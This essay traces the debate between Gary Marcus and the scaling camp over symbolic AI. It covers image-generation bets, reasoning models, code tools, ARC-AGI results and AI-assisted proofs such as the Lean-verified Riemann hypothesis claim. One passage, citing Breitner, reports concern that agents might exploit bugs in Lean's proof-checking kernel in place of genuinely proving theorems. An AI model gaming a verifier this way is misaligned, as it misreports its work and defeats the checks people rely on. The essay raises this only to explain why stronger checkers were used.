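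GPT-4o had needed only one try for each picture. A program that got such scenes right half the time would get all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so GPT-4o was probably well above the level the bet required. This is good evidence against Vitor's view that the problem was as hard as general intelligence, since GPT-4o was far from that. It is weaker evidence that size alone was enough, because the design had also changed. DALL-E 2 was a separate program that worked from CLIP's summary of the caption, whereas OpenAI had built the new image generator into the language model. Alexander was right that such mistakes would go away, but it took three years instead of a few months.

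Alexander also showed where GPT-4o still failed. He asked for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The fox was to be reading a newspaper about his bet. The picture was nearly right, but the raven sat on a shoulder that did not properly belong to the fox. Alexander compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when models could plan a picture, draw part of it and then check the prompt again.

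### Could the models have trained on the test?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but disputed the implication in Alexander's opening sentence that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so pictures and discussions of them could have ended up in the training data. Companies also pay people to produce extra examples of what their models are known to get wrong. They keep their training data secret, so outsiders could not check. Marcus had raised the same worry in 2022.

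Outsiders can, however, keep the structure of a prompt and change the words. Having memorized a picture of a raven with a key doesn't help a program when the prompt asks for something else. Marcus, in *It's like déjà vu all over again*, had tried this with DALL-E 3. He added a bowl of cherries to the horse and the astronaut to avoid repeating the famous wording, and none of the images showed a horse riding an astronaut. Google's Gemini eventually produced one after several rounds of corrections.

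Marcus reports in *Image generation* that he repeated the original prompt on Imagen 4 in June 2025 and that the model failed four times out of four. He took this as evidence that little had changed. The result also counts against the simplest form of his own suspicion, because Google had had three years to train on one of the best-known failed prompts in the field, and its newest image generator still got it wrong.

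GPT-4o did better, including on new wordings, which memorized pictures cannot easily explain. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, changed two of Marcus's 2022 examples, asking for a purple sphere on a red prism on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby, and for a horse riding a cowboy. GPT-4o got both right. It also correctly drew a new prompt from Marcus, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it.

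Training on many varied examples of the same kind could explain why a model stops making a particular mistake. But at some point such training teaches the skill itself rather than just helping the model pass the test. Li and Webb's small networks learned to represent roles separately from tokens only when their training data was large and varied. If a company trains its model on thousands of examples of odd things riding other odd things, and the model can then handle pairs it has never seen, it has learned something general about riding. It may still fail on other relations, and Marcus's complaint about "Band-Aid solutions" is that such fixes do not carry over from one problem to the next.

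Some of his new prompts support his view. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

The errors in Marcus's picture all concern the number of parts, and each makes the drawing more like an ordinary person, bear or bicycle. Long prompts are hard partly because independent errors add up, as they do over the digits of a long sum, but these errors do not look independent. GPT-4o may have correctly processed who was carrying what and still drawn the kinds of body most common in its training data.

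The same pull is clearer with watches, which image generators tend to draw at 10:10, the time shown in most advertisements. When Marcus asked Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, it drew the wrong time. The commenter also failed to get a correct watch from GPT-4o, but then asked the chatbot for a diagram of one in drawing code. The hands were still wrong, though no longer at 10:10, and Claude, another company's model, got a similar diagram almost right. The commenter concluded that the problem was in drawing the image rather than understanding the request. In 2022 Marcus had used the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Imagen could draw the horse when the request was reworded, which showed that it had misread the original sentence. The commenter's argument is weaker because Claude is a different model and writing code is a different task.

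In April 2026 a Twitter user jokingly combined Marcus's test with one from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who asks new models for a pelican riding a bicycle. The prompt described a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican that is riding a bicycle. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew all four in the right order and added an unrequested road sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". This is only one picture, and both halves of the prompt were already famous, but a program that only matched keywords would have been very unlikely to get the order right.

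These new tests involve a handful of pictures each, usually chosen by someone arguing a position. Together they make it hard to maintain that image generators cannot tell "a horse riding an astronaut" from its reverse, the failure that started the argument. They provide much less evidence about how often the programs get an unfamiliar prompt right, which is the question Marcus has moved to. In July 2025 he offered Alexander a new bet that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour, but he did not say how long a search could take and still count as easy.

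## Reasoning models, tools and changing positions, 2023 to 2025

On November 1, 2023, a student in Cambridge, England, asked Sam Altman whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. Altman, who had mocked Marcus's essay about the wall the year before, replied that "we need another breakthrough". As The Decoder reported in *Sam Altman on AGI* (2023), he thought language models could still get a lot better. He said the missing abilities might emerge if someone pushed the models far enough, but he did not expect this to happen within reasonable limits. He would not call a system a superintelligence unless it could discover new physics, and he doubted that training it to imitate human text would enable it to do so.

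Marcus translated Altman's remarks on Twitter as "Deep learning is hitting a wall". LeCun took them to mean that scaling up language models was giving diminishing returns. Two weeks later Marcus called the remarks his "sweetest vindication". LeCun's version was closer to what Altman had said, since Altman was talking about models trained on human text, not deep learning in general, and did not mention symbols. OpenAI's next major advance came from a new way of training the same kind of network.

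### How reasoning models learn

To make a reasoning model, developers give a trained language model many problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wrote that o1 had learned to break problems into simpler steps, correct its own mistakes and try a different approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one try at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time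 to think. However, human raters did not prefer the early version's answers on some ordinary writing tasks.

Both sides of the debate cited reasoning models as support for their views. Marcus wrote in 2025 that these models used ideas from classical AI when they searched through several solutions and combined the results. *o1: a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, called o1 "a new frontier of the bitter lesson". According to the essay, o1 used no explicit search algorithm and had learned to search by writing out its reasoning.

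OpenAI kept the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. DeepSeek got good results by rewarding correct answers. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo, but found that it did not work well for this purpose. Marcus's description fits some of the extra steps OpenAI added around o1. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came without either step.

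### What a code interpreter adds

GPT-3 could not determine whether a string of binary digits had an odd or even number of 1s. A one-line Python program can do this for a string of any length. A model with a code interpreter therefore only needs to write that line correctly, because the interpreter does the counting.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, describe how a model can learn to run code while it reasons. The model reasons in words until it starts a computation by writing code between two markers. After the closing marker, the system pauses the model, runs the code and inserts the result, or an error message, into the text. The model then continues its reasoning using that output.

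Feng and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance trained the model in two stages. They first replaced some of the calculations in written solutions to mathematics problems with code and its output, and trained the model to imitate the edited solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The model got no extra reward for using code or for writing code that ran.

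| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning with text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Examples of code use, without reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Examples of code use, then reinforcement learning | 67.0% | 49.3% |

By the end of training, the model used code in about 98% of its answers, which had become about 40% shorter. It had also learned to correct its code after an error message. The researchers write that it discovered how best to use the tool "without human priors". This overstates the case, since the first stage had shown it where code was useful. But the second stage added 26 percentage points on the 2024 exam without any change to the interpreter.

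When OpenAI released its next models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, it said it had also used reinforcement learning to teach them how to use tools and to reason about when to use them (OpenAI, 2025). In some earlier systems, a separate program or model decided when to use a tool, as TechTalks explained in *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI’s new reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI also reported that it had used about ten times as much computing power as before for both reinforcement learning and thinking time, and that performance was still improving.

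### Marcus claims vindication

In July 2025, a few days after Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4, Marcus published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). He argued that a language model that calls a Python interpreter is a neurosymbolic system by definition. He quoted François Chollet, who had written that this was obvious and that AlphaGo had been neurosymbolic too. Marcus also recalled that Hinton had attributed recent progress to data and not to "people putting programs inside", which OpenAI had now done.

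Marcus's evidence was that models did better with such tools. ChatGPT without the interpreter filled a crossword grid with nonwords such as "RCRCT", while o3 wrote a program and produced a proper grid. He also cited Apple's 2025 puzzle study, in which models that had to write out every move without code failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

Marcus thought a chart from the Grok 4 launch settled the argument. It showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Grok 4 got about 25% right without tools and about 39% with them. Without tools, the curve seemed to be leveling off as xAI added computing power. Marcus acknowledged that the chart's units of computing power were unclear. A bigger problem for his argument is that the tools included web search, which can help a model find an obscure fact without any rule-based reasoning.

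Marcus was right about models that use Python. The interpreter, which people wrote, performs operations over variables and makes the models more reliable at calculation. This counts strongly against Hinton's view that hybrids were a mistake.

However, Marcus also wrote that companies were "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". He was right about the interpreter, but OpenAI and ByteDance had trained their models to use it. His argument didn't depend on this claim, because he had told Browning and LeCun in 2022 that a learned hybrid is still a hybrid. By that standard, o3 is a hybrid however it learned to use Python.

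The scaling camp could answer that more training had made other hand-built machinery unnecessary, and the best evidence is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students, OpenAI gave o1 extra training on code and combined it with a hand-designed strategy. The system split each problem into parts and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It then ran the programs on random inputs, grouped those with the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

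OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems without that strategy. OpenAI generated 1,024 answers to each problem with o3 and submitted the 50 that had used the most thinking. o3 scored 396 points, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs, a method it had learned on its own.

The result fit the pattern Sutton had described, since a general method with more training had beaten one that relied on a strategy hand-designed for the task. But o3 still used a symbolic tool, writing programs and running them on a conventional computer. The scaling camp could therefore cite o3 for how it acquired its skill, and Marcus could cite it for part of how it computes.

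### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet had introduced a test in 2019 that was meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has not practiced. Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has a few pairs of small colored grids, showing each grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change, such as moving every shape until it touches a wall, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. Like Marcus's task with four binary numbers, the test requires finding a general rule from a handful of examples.

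Scaling alone had barely raised scores on ARC-AGI, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Hybrid systems did much better. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that Jeremy Berman reached 53% by having a language model write programs, improving them with an evolutionary method and running them in an interpreter. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports a top score of 55.5% in that year's contest. Some leading entries used neural networks to guide a search for programs, while others adjusted a network's weights on each puzzle's examples.

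On December 20, 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI test, announced results for an early version of o3. It scored 75.7% with six answers per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated the costs at about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would charge about $5. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, so practice with the format may explain part of its advantage.

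Chollet had long argued that scaling was not enough, and he thought the result supported him. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that nobody could have reached this score by spending more computing power on GPT-4. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, which he compared to programs. But he noted that these were instructions in ordinary language for the model to follow, not "executable symbolic programs" like those he had recommended. The result counts against simply making GPT-4 bigger, but it does not support Marcus's view that a system needs explicit symbolic machinery, because a model reasoning in words had beaten hybrids that ran code.

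ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, left out puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes it as a test of compositional generalization and reports that GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 0%. Chollet and his colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

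Part of this improvement may have come from training for the test. According to a 2026 article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet believed that OpenAI had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2025 on training models with new puzzles generated from the public ones. He called this "preemptive brute forcing". Marcus had raised a similar suspicion about Alexander's picture prompts. Memorization is harder to use as an explanation when every puzzle has its own rule, though a model can still learn the kinds of rules that puzzle designers like. Even if the models were trained this way, 95.8% is strong evidence that they can combine rules in unfamiliar ways, which critics had doubted.

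### A solver without a neural network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, two independent researchers, Case and Danger (2026), tested how far a purely symbolic program could get on the same puzzles. They named the program AlexNot, a play on AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012. AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid with as few errors as possible. It uses an evolutionary search, which builds new candidates from the better existing ones. Hand-written pattern matchers, based on the basic concepts the puzzles use, guide the search towards promising candidates.

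AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare the score to those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest, and estimate that AlexNot was more than 5,000 times cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because the contest used hidden puzzles, while anyone can look at the public ones.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they say is higher than either system scored alone. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

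AlexNot scored far below GPT-6.2 Astra but far above GPT-4.5, which scored 0% and cost vastly more to build. This is good evidence for Marcus's claim that built-in knowledge and explicit rules can save a lot of data and computing power. It is weaker evidence that they could replace large-scale training, since AlexNot failed most of the puzzles and people had designed it for a narrow kind of problem.

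### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman had compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject, but many people were disappointed. Some ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Altman admitted that the company had mishandled parts of the launch.

In an essay, Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and discussed a new study from Arizona State University, in which chains of thought worked on problems like those in training but broke down on problems that differed from them. He wrote that this weakness, which he had found in 1998, remained even in the latest models. The study does not support such a broad claim, because it used small models trained from scratch on transformations of letters. It shows that chains of thought do not guarantee generalization,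 but it could not measure how well GPT-5 generalized.

GPT-5 was better than o3 at most things, though by less than people had hoped. It scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2, against 3% for o3 and 16% for Grok 4. Marcus was right that GPT-5 was not AGI and that it still made things up. Despite the disappointment, its successors solved most of ARC-AGI-2 and proved new theorems over the following year. Marcus's broader forecast that generative AI would "soon flame out", made in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), had already proved wrong, and more people were using it in 2026 than ever.

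### Doubts about scaling, without symbols

The next two well-known doubters came from the side Marcus had been arguing against. In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models were a dead end. He said they learn to predict what people would say, but not what will happen in the world. He also said they have no goals of their own by which to judge whether an action was right, and do not keep learning from what happens to them once in use. Sutton was less sure than many people that language models were the best example of "The Bitter Lesson", because they depend so heavily on text written by people. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

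Marcus welcomed the interview as a sign that even Sutton had turned against pure language models. But Sutton had praised reinforcement learning in much the same terms at the Montreal event in 2020, and had not moved any closer to symbols. A November *Nature* article, republished in *Scientific American* as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It also reports that LeCun considered neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with how neural networks learn.

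Ilya Sutskever spoke to Patel that November. He had worked with Hinton on AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and been its chief scientist while it developed GPT-3 and GPT-4. By 2025 he ran his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said it was now time for research again, with much bigger computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

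Sutskever's main reason was close to Marcus's. He said that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and gave the example of teenagers, who learn to drive in about ten hours. But he looked for the remedy in better learning. He was interested in value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it is finished, and suggested that emotions do something similar for people. A few days later he added that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that something important would still be missing, though he did not suggest that the missing part was symbolic.

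Altman, Sutton and Sutskever had all either come to agree with Marcus that scaling up language models was not enough or said so all along, but none of them endorsed symbols. Chollet did, and The Decoder reports that he wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning. In the abstract for *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), presented at a conference workshop, he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

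Marcus also had more support among ordinary researchers than one would guess from these famous names. When the AAAI surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary. One reason for the interest, according to Scientific American, is that hybrid systems can learn from fewer examples. Jiayuan Mao, who had just completed her PhD at MIT, worked on a system that answers questions about objects in a scene, such as whether one is behind another. She said a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. A hybrid that recognized the objects with a network and worked out their relations with a symbolic program needed a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it still got 92% right.

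### The software around AI agents

In 2026 Marcus had a new example in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which lets a language model carry out long tasks by reading files, running commands and checking the results. After its source code leaked that spring, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) to a section more than 3,000 lines long with 486 branch points, where a condition determines what the program does next. He thought the pioneers of classical AI would have recognized it at once. He concluded that Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic" rather than because of scaling. On Twitter, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around the model.

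When someone asked Marcus why he treated the labs' use of such tools as a failure, he replied that he did not, and that he had welcomed the trend in both essays. He was still arguing against pure scaling, as he did that year in an academic review, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026).

The size of the program around the neural network is weak evidence about where an agent's ability comes from. Nearly all software, including web browsers and the programs that train neural networks, consists of explicit rules. Much of an agent's code handles permissions, errors and connections to other programs, and it may be essential to the product without doing any of the reasoning. Claude Code is clearly a hybrid by Marcus's definition, but so is almost any useful product built around a neural network.

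Marcus had a better example in a robotics experiment from Tufts University, which he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026). Timothy Duggan and colleagues compared neural networks that controlled a robot directly with a hybrid system that used a network for perception and a symbolic planner for choosing moves. On a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural system 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practiced, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never succeeded. The hybrid also used far less energy. In this case the planner did the reasoning, although Marcus acknowledged that the system was built specifically for this purpose.

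A fairer test of his claim about agents would change the model and the surrounding software separately. Results on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, come close to this. The benchmark replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. The best models scored under 1% at launch, and ARC Prize announced a record of 1.5% around June in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

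In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that determines which tools a model can use and what information is kept between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, 2026). ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model, and it carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one.

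With similar basic software, newer models raised the best score by about 61 percentage points in a few months, and better software then added another 37. Marcus is right that the software matters a great deal, but the newer models produced the larger gain, and the better software helped by preserving the model's own reasoning, not by reasoning for it.

In the notes it wrote with the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for each game. It recorded a player's position as "P=(24,20)" and a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first binds a variable to a value and the second is a sequence of operations, and Marcus's definition of symbol manipulation includes both. ARC Prize cautioned that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and did not call Astra AGI.

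## Mathematics as a test of both positions

Mathematical proof is about as close to pure symbol manipulation as human work gets. Each step follows from earlier ones by explicit rules, and the result holds for every value its variables can take. By late 2026, though, neural networks were finding proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Marcus could cite the logic and the software that checked it, and the scaling camp the networks that had produced the arguments.

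Symbolic software can do three jobs in mathematics. It can help search for a proof by working out what follows from what, provide a training signal by marking which of a network's practice attempts were correct, and check a finished proof. Marcus's case is strongest when the software helps with the search, because it then does some of the reasoning, and weakest when it only checks the result, since a correct proof is correct whether or not anyone checks it. The training signal is harder to classify, because a network may need the software to learn but not to work afterwards.

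| Case | Search | Training signal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Symbolic program, with a network suggesting additions to the diagram | Symbolic program | Symbolic program |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Network, with Lean carrying out each step | Lean | Lean |
| OpenAI and Google at the 2025 Olympiad | Network | Not fully disclosed | People |
| OpenAI's proofs, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Lean for 42% of results |
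| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude and a mathematician, with Lean's part unclear | Not disclosed | Lean |

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best high school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In January 2024 Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which solves the contest's geometry problems. Its symbolic program starts from the given facts and keeps applying rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts.

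The symbolic program gets stuck when a proof needs a point or line that isn't in the diagram. For example, it is easy to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles once someone draws a line from the top to the middle of the base, which splits the triangle into matching halves. There is no limit to the lines one could draw, and rules alone are a poor guide to which one will help. AlphaGeometry's network suggests an addition, the symbolic program tries again, and the two take turns until they find a proof. The symbolic program had also produced the network's training data, 100 million problems with proofs, by deducing whatever it could about randomly generated diagrams.

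Trinh and colleagues tested the parts separately on 30 Olympiad problems. The symbolic program solved 14 by itself, 18 with hand-written advice about what to draw, and 25 with the trained network. GPT-4 alone solved none. These results are some of the best evidence for hybrids in the debate. But a few months later, Shiven Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the 30 without any network, by adding an algebraic method from the 1970s to the symbolic program. Olympiad geometry suits symbolic programs unusually well, because a short list of rules covers nearly all of it.

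AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced that July, handles other kinds of problem and writes its proofs in Lean. A Lean proof starts with the statement to be proved as its goal. To prove that 0 + n = n for every whole number n, a user can give the command for induction, and Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones: that the statement is true for 0, and that if it is true for n, it is also true for n + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain. AlphaProof treats this as a game like Go, in which the remaining goals are the position and the commands are the moves. A network picks promising moves, and a tree search explores them.

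DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof practiced by trying to prove or disprove them. Each proof that Lean verified became training material. Because Lean could verify proofs that no person had written, the network was not limited to imitating people.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Marcus cited both systems that month to argue that the future of AI was neurosymbolic. They fit his description well, since both relied on symbolic software.

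### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits and without Lean or any other tools. Former medalists graded OpenAI's answers, and the Olympiad's graders marked Google's. Harmonic, a startup whose system writes its proofs in Lean, solved the same five of the six problems. So at this level, systems didn't need formal proof to win gold, and using it didn't lead to a higher score. DeepMind had moved from a hybrid to a language model in a year and gained seven points, though on a different set of problems.

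These results count against the claim that networks need symbolic software to reason through a long proof. They are weaker evidence about whether training needs such software, because neither company published its full method. OpenAI's Alexander Wei did say that proofs several pages long are hard to check automatically, and that his team had gone beyond rewarding answers that a program can easily verify.

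*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, an article in Quanta Magazine (2026), dates the turning point in AI's mathematical ability to that summer. Contest problems are still an odd measure of research ability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group Epoch AI that professionals might take longer than the best students to solve some of these problems, partly because the professionals would be less motivated.

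### OpenAI's October proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By these figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others repaired, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level.

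One result was a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. For n numbers, the usual method takes time proportional to n log n, and the new one lowers the power of log n from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to use it in practice soon, but he thought mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all the papers could find practical uses for some of them. He also describes how a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson disagreed with the group, but he wanted human understanding to stay at the center of mathematics.

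Marcus responded the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), complaining that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or whether the two had gone back and forth. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain".

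His question mattered because the answer would show whether Lean had taken part in the search. OpenAI's release offers some indirect evidence. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and the rest were presented as ordinary written mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT's most expensive subscription provides, too little for a search by thousands of agents. Lean may still have been important in training. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and for those ten it provided summaries of the model's attempts, not its actual reasoning.

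Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the problem they meant to solve. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the October results matched the intended problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the endless sum

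ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. Computers had confirmed the rule for trillions of zeros, but checking individual zeros cannot prove it for all of them.

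On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge explained that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They used four conditions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier:

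- **The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean by it.** Alpöge had used the definition in mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
- **The code has to compile.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **The code has to prove that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with mathlib's definition and found them identical.
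- **The proof has to be valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the kernel that year, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner had seen no agent do this unless someone asked it to. Still, he had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports another check, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

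On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the same hypothesis without a formal proof. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

Formal proofs on this scale were new. Mathlib had only about two million lines, though hundreds of people or more had built it over several years. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Translating mathematics into formal language, also a task in Marcus's wagers, had until recently been slow work for specialists.

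### Who deserves the credit

Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release. But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he gave much of the credit to Alpöge, Lean and mathlib, and thought AI could not have found the proof alone. He called Lean a "symbolic AI solving system" and doubted that the approach would work in fields without anything like Lean or mathlib. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that led to little else.

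He was right about the human guidance. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a different result about the zeta function. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge says he chose the combination of ideas to pursue and found a promising setting for it. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

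However, Alpöge's guidance has no bearing on whether a network needs symbols, because it came from a person and not a symbolic system. It shows that Claude was not fully autonomous. Other results needed much less guidance. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

Lean's contribution is harder to judge. It can complete some routine steps automatically, but its documented use here was to check the arguments. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the ideas came before the code. But Lean may well have helped with the search too, because a program that rejects faulty steps can be very useful while someone is still building such a long argument.

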